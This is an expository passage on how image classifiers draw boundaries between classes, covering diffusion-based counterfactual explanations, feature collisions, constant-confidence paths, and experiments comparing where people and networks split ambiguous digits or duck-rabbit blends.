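One can also start with a list of features and test each of them, rather than collect ties and look for a common feature. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) does this with a method called DiffEx. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, lists features for a type of image, from broad ones such as facial hair to specific ones such as a goatee. An editor based on a diffusion model adds each feature to sample images, and DiffEx records the classifier's average score on the edited images. DiffEx keeps the features with the highest scores and tries more specific versions and combinations of them.

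DiffEx found that a collar made a cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to choose the label "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that more of the dogs than the cats in the training photographs wore collars. The classifier's category "dog" therefore seems to include the collar as well as the animal's own features.

DiffEx's results show which images a feature could bring to a tie, although DiffEx doesn't search for ties. If adding a collar raises the dog logit by 2 relative to the cat logit, it produces a tie only in an image where the cat logit was ahead by 2. An image where the cat logit was ahead by 8 would keep its cat label, even though the classifier responds to the collar in both cases.

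Testing features separately can also miss those that have a large effect only in combination. Changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone in a photograph of a face had little effect on an age classifier, but changing both made it rate the person as much younger.

The conclusion about collars depends on the edit changing only the collar. An edit that adds a collar might also change the fur around the neck, and the classifier might be responding to the fur. Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how well the edits avoided other changes, and the average rating was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

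In another study, participants chose the feature that best explained an edited image of a bird. They were right 88% of the time with DiffEx and 77% with StylEx, an earlier GAN-based method. But with DiffEx they also saw the name of the feature, and the study tested whether people understood the edit, not whether the edit explained the classifier.

A fixed list also leaves out features that nobody thought to include. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, reduce this problem by taking concepts from the image under study. They apply their method to classifiers that judge whether a photograph is private, which depends on context and on who is judging.

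### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Comparing two classifiers can reveal a feature that is on no list. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, adjust the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make the difference

p_f(y) − p_g(y)

as large as possible, where p_f(y) and p_g(y) are the confidences of two classifiers f and g in the same class y. The search starts from an ordinary generated image of that class.

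In one test, f was a classifier based on CLIP and g was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. CLIP matches images with text, so f labels an image by comparing it with the name of each class. For the class "waffle iron", the search produced images of waffles without an iron. CLIP's confidence in "waffle iron" was 1.00, while ConvNeXt's was 0.01 or less. Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of waffles and got similar results. They attribute the mistake to the way CLIP matches parts of a class name. CLIP also labelled pictures of a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", which supports this explanation.

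The waffle pictures lie between the two classifiers' boundaries, like the digits that Wei and colleagues steered between two networks, so neither classifier is evenly split on them. They show that a waffle alone is enough for one classifier but not for the other.

DiG-IN can also move an image across a single classifier's boundary. The CLIP classifier labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge". When Augustin and colleagues altered such images until the label became "viaduct", the arches changed shape. They conclude that the classifier distinguishes these bridges by the shape of the arch, so it can mistake a narrow stone bridge for a steel one. They illustrate this with only two images, so this conclusion is less certain than the result for waffles.

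### Different images with the same features

If an edit to an image changes the classifier's output, the classifier responds to something in the edit. But an image can change a great deal without affecting the output. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, trace one cause to rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, whether it is −1 or −6.

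Suppose three such units receive the inputs 2, −1 and −3 for one image and 2, −6 and −0.5 for another. Both images produce the outputs 2, 0 and 0, so every later layer receives the same numbers and the classifier gives both images the same confidences. Li and colleagues call this a feature collision.

To find collisions with a target image, they start from any image and adjust it until two conditions hold:

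- Units with a positive input for the target receive the same input for the new image.
- All other units receive inputs of zero or less.

The search also makes the input of one chosen unit as negative as possible, so choosing different units gives different images. If these images meet both conditions exactly at the network's first layer, every weighted average of them does too, because the units' inputs are linear in the pixels. A few examples therefore define a region of collisions.

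Li and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units and an accuracy of 96.6%. They made two sets of five images that collided with a picture of a 7, starting one set from the 7 itself and the other from a different digit. They blended the five images of each set in 2,000 random ways. The network labelled every blend a 7 with a confidence of 1.0, even though the images in the second set clearly did not look like 7s.

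These collisions were approximate, but there must also be many exact ones. Each digit has 784 pixels, and matching the inputs of at most 256 units leaves at least 528 independent directions in which the digit can change slightly without any effect. This count ignores the limits on pixel values, which rule out some of the changes.

Li and colleagues also searched VGG-16, an ImageNet network from 2014, for collisions that differed visibly from each other. They built images from patches of real photographs, starting from a picture of a church, and searched for collisions with a cleaver. The network labelled all 2,000 blends of the resulting images "cleaver", with an average confidence of 0.80. The images were about a quarter as far apart as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

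If an image is a tie, every image with the same features is also a tie. But this explanation of collisions holds only approximately for the many newer networks that use smoother functions in place of rectified linear units.

### Paths of nearly constant confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found large changes of this kind without relying on rectified linear units. Their method turns a source image, such as a goose, into something that looks like a target image, such as a dog, while the network stays confident that it is a goose:

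1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and the current image, and the gradient v of the network's loss for "goose".
2. Subtract from Δ the part that is parallel to v, which leaves Δ − (Δ·v/‖v‖²)v. A small step in this direction hardly changes the confidence.
3. Move a fraction of the way along it, and add a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose" in case the surface of constant confidence curves away.
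4. Repeat until the image is close to the target. Stop earlier if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

Suppose the image has only two pixel values, the difference from the target is (3, 4), and the gradient is (1, 0). Subtracting the part parallel to the gradient, (3, 0), leaves (0, 4). If the loss is linear, the search ends 3 units from the target, which is the target's distance from the surface of constant confidence. This distance is usually tiny in image networks, for the same reasons that adversarial examples lie close to photographs, so the path can end at an image that looks just like the target.

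Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources and paired each with five targets from other classes. They tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, each with and without adversarial training. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the final image and the target, on a scale from 0 to 255. It also gives the average confidence in the source class at the source, along the straight line from the source to the final image, and across the triangle formed by the source and two final images.

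| Network | Difference from target | Confidence at source | Confidence along line | Confidence across triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the normally trained networks, the final image differs from the target by only two or three brightness levels, and confidence in the source class stays high on average all the way from the source image to the final one. The average could hide a short dip, but the result was very different for targeted adversarial attacks. ResNet-50's confidence in a class fell almost to zero in the middle of the line from a photograph of that class to an image that an attack had moved into it.

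Adversarial training did not remove these paths. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, confidence stayed high over much more of the triangle, so the network was insensitive to a wider range of changes. The adversarially trained DeiT-S did somewhat better, because its final images still showed traces of the source.

Along all these paths, the network's confidence in one class stays high, so none of the images are ties. The same method could also follow the boundary, though Balasubramanian and colleagues did not try this. Using the gradient of the logit difference g in step 2, and correcting towards g = 0 in step 3, should give a path made entirely of ties, provided no third class has a higher logit. Such a path could probably lead from a tie that looks like a mixture of a cat and a dog to one that looks like a teapot.

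A few boundary images therefore aren't enough to show how a classifier defines a category. Each is one member of a huge set, and which members are found depends partly on the search method. In the example with fur and ears, every image with E = 0 is a tie, however much fur it shows. Ten ties with thick fur would suggest that fur matters, although it has no effect on the choice between cat and dog.

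The inference at the start of this section still holds, because it depends on comparing two images and not on what the evenly split image looks like. If rounding only the ears removes the cat class's lead, the classifier uses the ears in that image, even if it would also be evenly split on an image of a teapot.

Findings about one classifier's boundary may not hold for another with the same accuracy. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) searched within a fixed budget for a nearby point that a model would label differently. On MNIST, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two models whose accuracy differed by one point. Replacing the final linear classifier while keeping the features fixed also changed the results. They searched among features instead of pixels, so their work shows that the boundaries differ, but not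 how the corresponding images would look.

### Three readings of a tie

An image can produce a tie between cat and dog because it has features of both animals, features of neither, or a pattern that people can't see. The confidences and logits of an ordinarily trained classifier don't reliably distinguish these cases.

Removing features is the most direct check. If the picture contains features of both animals, removing either animal's features should make the classifier favour the other. A clear cat with an invisible pattern has no visible dog features to remove, but slight blurring or a little random noise should destroy the pattern and make the classifier favour cat again. Random changes similarly restored the correct labels of barely adversarial images in the tests by He and colleagues. If the picture has features of neither animal, there is nothing recognisable to remove.

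Augustin and colleagues give an example of how much a background feature can matter. They altered two photographs of fiddler crabs to reduce the activity of one unit in a ResNet-50, which removed the sand but left the crab almost unchanged. Confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04 in one photograph and from 0.86 to 0.16 in the other. Somewhere between each photograph and its altered version, "fiddler crab" tied with another class, although the crab was still visible. However, a search that targets a unit inside the network can also make changes too faint to see, and these may have contributed to the drop. Painting out the sand by hand would show whether removing it is enough to lower the confidence this much.

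The distance to real examples helps identify a tie with features of neither class. Gemou and colleagues measure how far a point is from its 20th-nearest example of the new class, using the network's features, to distinguish label changes that end near real data from those that don't. For a tie, one could measure the distance to both classes. If both distances are large, the image probably resembles neither class. If both are small, it may have features of both. But an invisible pattern can also move a picture of a cat close to dogs in feature space, so this check can't replace blurring.

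Repeating the search with another generator tests whether a visible feature of the evenly split images comes from the classifier. If the images from each generator have different visible features, those features may come from the generators while something else balances the two classes.

The closest comparison is between DiffEx, which uses a diffusion model, and StylEx, which uses a GAN. For cats and dogs, both lists of important features include pointed ears and an open or closed mouth, but only DiffEx's list includes the collar. Kazimi and colleagues took the StylEx features from earlier work, so the classifiers may have differed as well as the generators. A controlled test would run both methods on the same classifier.

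Real photographs show whether a feature matters outside generated and edited images, as they did for waffles and mortarboards. For the short-barred 7s, one could collect handwritten 7s with short and long bars, match them for slant and thickness, and compare their average logit differences. If the logits are nearly tied on the short-barred ones, Gomes and colleagues are probably right about the bar. If the network confidently labels them 7, the ties must depend on something else in the generated images, possibly a pattern that people can't see.

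## Whether people draw the line in the same place

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a network to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that constructs images and has people label them. The algorithm uses the labels to learn where the boundary lies, as Hwang's group did with network inversion. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that it typically constructed images such as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's labels were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

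Baum and Lang had earlier tested the approach on artificial problems, with a second network supplying the labels. On the larger problems, networks were stuck at about 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours of ordinary training, so asking for well-chosen labels looked attractive. But a person may give different answers when shown the same input near the boundary more than once, whereas a network always gives the same answer.

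An image near the boundary can also be of poor quality. In *Distinct effects of stimulus reliability and boundary distance on confidence and accuracy*, Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2025) distinguish the quality of what an observer sees from its distance to the observer's boundary. A blurry image between a 5 and a 7 is hard to label for both reasons, so inconsistent answers don't show where people would draw the line among clearly drawn digits.

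### Leaving the boundary undecided

One response was to design learning methods that don't need reliable answers near the boundary. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (*Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, 1995) assumed that answers there may be wrong or "don't care", and that the examples a learner encounters never come from that region. They extended Baum's algorithm to learn a category defined by two linear conditions (for example, that two weighted sums of the inputs both exceed a threshold), even if people mislabel inputs near its edge.

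Angluin and colleagues let the person say "I don't know", and in one version of their model the finished classifier may label such inputs either way. They reason that if a person can't be sure whether a blurry digit is a 5 or a 7, the classifier's label for it doesn't matter. Their proofs are about logical formulas and similar categories, not images.

If real images never fall in the gap between two classes, it makes no practical difference whether a classifier and people put the boundary at the same place in that gap. The gap between digit classes is nearly empty, but MNIST contains a few images that Weiss and colleagues considered possibly ambiguous.

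Angluin and colleagues also distinguish between answers that vary when the question is repeated and answers that stay wrong. Taking the majority of the repeated answers can correct the first kind. Psychologists use the variation to locate an observer's boundary between two classes. If an observer calls an image a 5 on half the trials and a 7 on the other half, the image lies on that observer's boundary.

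### Digits between two classes

Generative models made it possible to show people cleaner in-between images. *xGEMs* (2018) describes a path through the codes of a variational autoencoder that turns a 5 into an image that a classifier labels 7. Along the path, the classifier's label changed from 5 to 8 to 7, although the intermediate digits already looked like 7s to the researchers. This is a single path, judged only by the researchers, but it shows that a person and a classifier can disagree about which classes meet along a path, as well as where.

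Vlaar (2021), in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, had volunteers and several kinds of network classify GAN images that range from one MNIST class to another. Networks with the same accuracy on the ordinary test set behaved differently on these images.

Vlaar also found that predictions varied less from one training run to the next in more accurate networks, even on images that people found hard to classify. If people are divided over an image, an answer that stays the same in every run may still be no better than the alternative. Vlaar leaves open how a network should behave when an image could plausibly belong to more than one class.

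### Showing people a network's ties

Wei and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 20,000 digit images from their diffusion model. They used the half-and-half loss described earlier to make 10,000 images near the boundary of a single classifier, 2,000 for each of five classifiers. The other 10,000 images, 1,000 for each of the ten pairs of classifiers, came from what they call controversial guidance, a search for images that two classifiers confidently label differently.

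Four hundred people each named the digit in 500 images, choosing from 0 to 9 without a time limit. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of them for scoring below 70% on check images. The remaining 246 people gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, which the researchers released as a dataset called variMNIST. They sorted the images by how often people chose the two digits that the search had aimed for:

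- **Success:** the two digits together received at least 80% of the answers, and each received at least 10%.
- **Bias:** the two digits together received at least 80%, but one of them received less than 10%.
- **Failure:** the two digits together received less than 80%.

Success and bias together accounted for nearly 80% of the images, and failures for the rest. The success rate was highest for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, where it was above 35%, but it was below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Bias was therefore probably more common than success overall. People usually saw one of the two intended digits, but often nearly all of them saw the same one.

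Even "success" is a weak sign that people were evenly divided, because each image received only about six answers. If five people see a 3 and one sees a 7, the image counts as a success. Suppose 95% of all people would call an image a 3 and 5% would call it a 7. The chance that at least one of six people answers 7 is 1 − 0.95⁶, so about 26% of such images would count as successes.

The response times give better evidence that some images were hard for individuals. People took longer over images that divided them, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between response time and the spread of the answers. If each person had seen a clear digit, but different people had seen different digits, they would have had little reason to hesitate.

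Controversial guidance had a higher success rate than searching for one classifier's ties, probably because controversial images are more likely to contain visible features of both digits. A tie needs only equal evidence for the two digits, and that evidence can be weak, while a controversial image has to make two classifiers confidently predict different digits.

The controversial images also show which classifiers' boundaries are closer to people's. People chose the digit that the search had steered a classifier towards nearly 60% of the time for a small VGG (a convolutional network) and for CORnet-Z, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. They did so about 30% of the time for a vision transformer and a fully connected network, and about 20% for logistic regression. VGG and the fully connected network differed this much despite having almost the same accuracy on ordinary digits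 (98.2% and 98.3%), which supports Vlaar's finding that classifiers with equal accuracy can behave differently between classes.

All five classifiers steered the same diffusion model, so the generator alone can't explain why people agreed with some classifiers much more often than with others.

### A network's uncertainty and people's uncertainty

A classifier can choose the same labels as people without being unsure about the same images. Wei and colleagues compared people's uncertainty with the network's using entropy, −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of people's answers (or the network's confidence) for each digit. Entropy is 0 if all six people give the same answer, 0.65 if they split five to one, and 1 if they split three to three.

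For VGG, the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08. Wei and colleagues then trained the network further on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and their own images labelled with people's answers, and the correlation rose to 0.74.

The first number shows that VGG's uncertainty across these images barely predicted how much people would disagree, so an image that splits VGG evenly may not split people. VGG was still one of the two classifiers whose confident labels people shared most often, so its confident answers could guide people's choices.

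The way the images were chosen may have lowered this correlation. For about 2,000 of the images, the search required VGG to be nearly tied between two classes. For about 4,000 others, it required VGG to be confident while another classifier confidently chose a different class. The correlation could be higher on a random sample of handwritten digits, most of which are easy for both people and networks.

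As the second number shows, the same VGG could predict human disagreement fairly well once its training data contained some, so the network's design did not cause the large difference between its uncertainty and people's. Ordinary MNIST training gives each image a single label, so the network never learns which 4s people would disagree about.

A change of temperature could not have produced the improvement either. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the images from most to least uncertain. When only two digits have appreciable confidence, temperature changes how uncertain the network is about each image but not that order. The extra training must therefore have changed which images the network was most uncertain about.

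The higher correlation isn't evidence that the original VGG and people shared a boundary, because the retrained network learned its uncertainty from people. Retraining also moved the network's boundary, so an image that was a tie for the original VGG may no longer be one. Searching on the retrained network is the way to find images that divide people, but studying what the original network learned still requires the original.

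### Different people, different boundaries

Asking whether a network draws the line where people do assumes that people agree with each other. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network for each participant. These copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting their participants' choices than the network trained on everyone's answers, mostly because they did better on the images that divided people. Accuracy rose for 241 of the 246 participants and fell for the other five.

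Some of these differences may not be perceptual. Someone who answers 1 whenever in doubt will differ predictably from someone who answers 7, even if the digits look the same to both. A personal network would learn either kind of difference.

The same person may also answer differently when shown the same image again. *Decision-Margin Consistency* argues that comparisons between people and networks must allow for this random variation, or they will underestimate how well the two agree. With about six answers per image, the measured spread of opinion is also imprecise, which alone would keep even a perfect model's correlation below 1.

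Wei and colleagues tested the personal networks by trying to make pairs of people disagree. They recruited 18 participants in six groups of three and paired everyone within each group, which made 18 pairs. Each participant labelled about 500 images, and the researchers trained a network on that person's labels. For each pair, they then generated about 180 images that the two people's networks labelled as different digits.

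An image counted as a success here if one person chose one of the two target digits and the other person chose the other. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first round of images. Among the successes, the share in which, as intended, each person chose the digit their own network had predicted rose by about 12 points.

Both increases were statistically significant, but the first is small. The second is better evidence for stable personal boundaries, since a merely ambiguous image would split a pair in either direction equally often. This result suggests the networks had learned something about who would see which digit. They were still far from controlling what people see, because most of the change was in the direction of disagreements rather than their frequency.

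Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with natural images from nine broad ImageNet categories. They reported that these images divided people more easily than digits did. The pairs that divided people most were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Training on the group's answers improved predictions by about 4%, and training on each person's own answers added about 2%. However, all the classifiers shared one CLIP image encoder and differed only in a final linear layer, so the test doesn't show whether the findings hold for a wider range of networks.

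### Small changes that affect people too

Earlier experiments tested whether people and networks share boundaries by altering ordinary photographs. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that some adversarial examples also mislead people who see them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people can often work out which label a network gave to an adversarial image. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle adversarial changes influence people's choices as well as a network's.

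These results seem to conflict with those of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. According to Wei and colleagues, that study found that changes made with adversarially trained networks affected people, but changes made with ordinary networks did not. The findings may be compatible if a faint change can slightly bias a forced choice without altering what a person clearly sees.

Even a reliable influence on people's judgments would not show that their boundary coincides with the network's. Suppose a change to an image moves a network from 90% cat to 90% dog and moves people from 99% cat to 97% cat. Both shift toward dog, but only the network crosses its boundary, and people remain far from theirs. Comparing the locations of the two boundaries requires a series of images that crosses both.

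### From duck to rabbit

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made such a series with Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hu and colleagues blended the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

e(α) = (1 − α)e_duck + αe_rabbit.

The prompt is purely a duck at α = 0 and purely a rabbit at α = 1. The 300 images cover five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance scales, which set how strongly the prompt controls the image, with ten images for each combination.

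Nineteen people saw every image for half a second and then had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". For each person and guidance scale, the researchers fitted a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of one answer at each point of the series:

P(rabbit | α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp[−β(α − PSE)]).

Here β sets how steep the curve is, and λ allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key on an obvious duck. PSE is the point of subjective equality. At α = PSE the exponential equals 1, so P is λ + (1 − 2λ)/2, which is one half for any λ.

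Suppose someone makes no slips (λ = 0) and chooses "rabbit" for 2 of the 10 images at α = 0.4 and for 6 of the 10 at α = 0.5. The log odds ln[P/(1 − P)] then equal β(α − PSE), where PSE is the point of subjective equality. They rise from −1.386 at 0.4 to 0.405 at 0.5, an increase of 1.79 over a distance of 0.1, so β is 17.9. The log odds are zero at the PSE, which is therefore 0.4 + 1.386/17.9 = 0.477. A real fit uses all five values of α.

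Hu and colleagues define bias as the point of subjective equality (PSE) minus 0.5, which is −0.023 in the example. A negative bias means that the observer switches to answering "rabbit" before the middle of the series. Sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the PSE, (1 − 2λ)β/4, which is 4.5 here.

They then showed the same images to eight ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the bias at three guidance scales and the sensitivity at two.

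| Observer | Bias, scale 2.5 | Bias, scale 7.5 | Bias, scale 15 | Sensitivity, scale 7.5 | Sensitivity, scale 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.015 | 6.37 | 6.79 |
| AlexNet | −0.138 | −0.082 | −0.036 | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.057 | 8.16 | 9.02 |
| CORnet-S | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.070 | 7.23 | 8.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.084 | −0.067 | −0.070 | 7.09 | 8.61 |
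| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.096 | −0.085 | −0.065 | 7.89 | 8.75 |
| MobileNetV3 | −0.118 | −0.098 | −0.070 | 8.30 | 8.93 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.100 | −0.081 | −0.064 | 7.92 | 8.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.073 | −0.045 | −0.055 | 8.54 | 9.03 |

Every classifier switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a lower α than people did. At a guidance scale of 7.5, ResNet-50 was evenly split at α = 0.419 and people at α = 0.480. The human curve has a slope of 6.37, so people would choose "rabbit" for only about 17% of the images at α = 0.419.

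The classifiers' designs made little difference. CORnet-S, a relative of the brain-inspired network that did so well at steering people's digit judgements, had the largest bias at a scale of 7.5. Modelling a classifier on the visual system evidently doesn't guarantee human-like boundaries.

The sensitivities are less certain because many of the averages lie outside their own 95% intervals. The human average, for example, is 6.37, but its interval is 4.38 to 5.90. Most classifiers have higher sensitivities than people whether one compares the averages or the intervals, but the size of the difference is unclear.

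### What counts as an even split

ImageNet has no class called "duck" or "rabbit", so Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's confidences for two duck classes (drake and red-breasted merganser) and for three rabbit classes (wood rabbit, hare and Angora). They then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages.

An image that is evenly split on this scale may not be an equal-confidence image. Suppose a classifier gives 0.10 to drake, 0.02 to merganser, 0.12 to wood rabbit, 0.05 to hare, 0.01 to Angora and 0.50 to goose. The duck classes and the rabbit classes both average 0.06, so the image counts as half duck and half rabbit, but the classifier labels it goose by a wide margin. Even if the goose class were excluded, drake and wood rabbit would not be tied.

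Averaging the confidences over each animal's classes also affects where the split falls. Adding them instead would make the classifiers' bias towards rabbits slightly larger, because there are three rabbit classes and only two duck classes, so averaging doesn't explain that bias.

To imitate a person's choices, the researchers treated the resulting number as a probability and drew a random answer from it for each image. They did this 19 times per classifier to match the 19 people. But the 19 simulated participants all come from the same classifier and the same 300 images, so their agreement does not show how much the results would change with new images.

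With this procedure, sensitivity also depends on the classifier's temperature, because a higher temperature flattens the curve. Part of the difference in sensitivity between people and classifiers may therefore come from calibration. Hu and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including internal noise and fatigue in people.

The midpoint of the series isn't a correct answer either, because an embedding halfway between two others (α = 0.5) doesn't guarantee an image halfway between a duck and a rabbit. If Stable Diffusion adds long ears early in the series, an observer with perfect judgement should have a point of subjective equality below 0.5. So people's lower bias doesn't mean they judged the images more correctly. It is only meaningful to compare people with classifiers on the same images.

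A second series, from elephant to rabbit, gave a less uniform result. At a guidance scale of 7.5, people's bias was 0.001, ResNet-50's was −0.010 and ConvNeXt's was −0.039, so the gaps were smaller than for ducks. At a scale of 2.5, people's bias was 0.026, larger in size than that of every classifier except AlexNet. Hu and colleagues' conclusion that people were again less biased than classifiers therefore doesn't hold at every setting. At a scale of 15, five of the eight classifiers were less sensitive than people.

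### What agreement would show about shared categories

A person and a classifier could have the same point of subjective equality and still use different features. The person might use the ears and the classifier the fur. If ears and fur change from duck-like to rabbit-like at the same rate along the series, both switch at the same place. They would classify an animal with rabbit fur and no ears differently, but the series doesn't contain one.

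Controversial images are designed to make classifiers disagree, so a classifier's agreement with people on them is stronger evidence of shared features than agreement along one blend. This evidence still only ranks the classifiers against each other. People agreed with VGG more often than with logistic regression on the images that Wei and colleagues made, but this test would not reveal any mistakes that VGG shares with all the other classifiers in the comparison.

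Disagreement about where the line falls is just as hard to interpret, because two observers can use the same features but require different amounts of evidence before they say "rabbit". Lowering all of ResNet-50's rabbit logits by about 2, or somewhat more, would move its point of subjective equality roughly to where people's is without changing the features it detects.

If ResNet-50 were biased toward "rabbit" in general, it should also have switched to "rabbit" much earlier than people did in the series between elephants and rabbits. But the gap there was only 0.011, compared with 0.061 for ducks. The cause is more likely to be something about the ducks, or about the images between ducks and rabbits.

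One possible explanation for the gap is that ImageNet's duck classes are narrow. An odd-looking duck might raise the classifier's confidence in "goose" or another bird, and that confidence would not count towards "duck". Hu and colleagues tested the classifiers on 120 images of clear ducks and rabbits from the two ends of the series, and seven classifiers made no mistakes while AlexNet made one. But the classifiers might still lose confidence in "duck" on less typical ducks in the middle. Counting related birds as ducks and fitting the curves again would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

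Differences between people give a scale for judging the remaining gap between them and ResNet-50. If the interval for people's average bias reflects how much the 19 participants varied, their individual points of subjective equality had a standard deviation of about 0.03. ResNet-50 would then be about two standard deviations from the average person, which is unusual for duck-rabbit judgments but not necessarily outside the human range.
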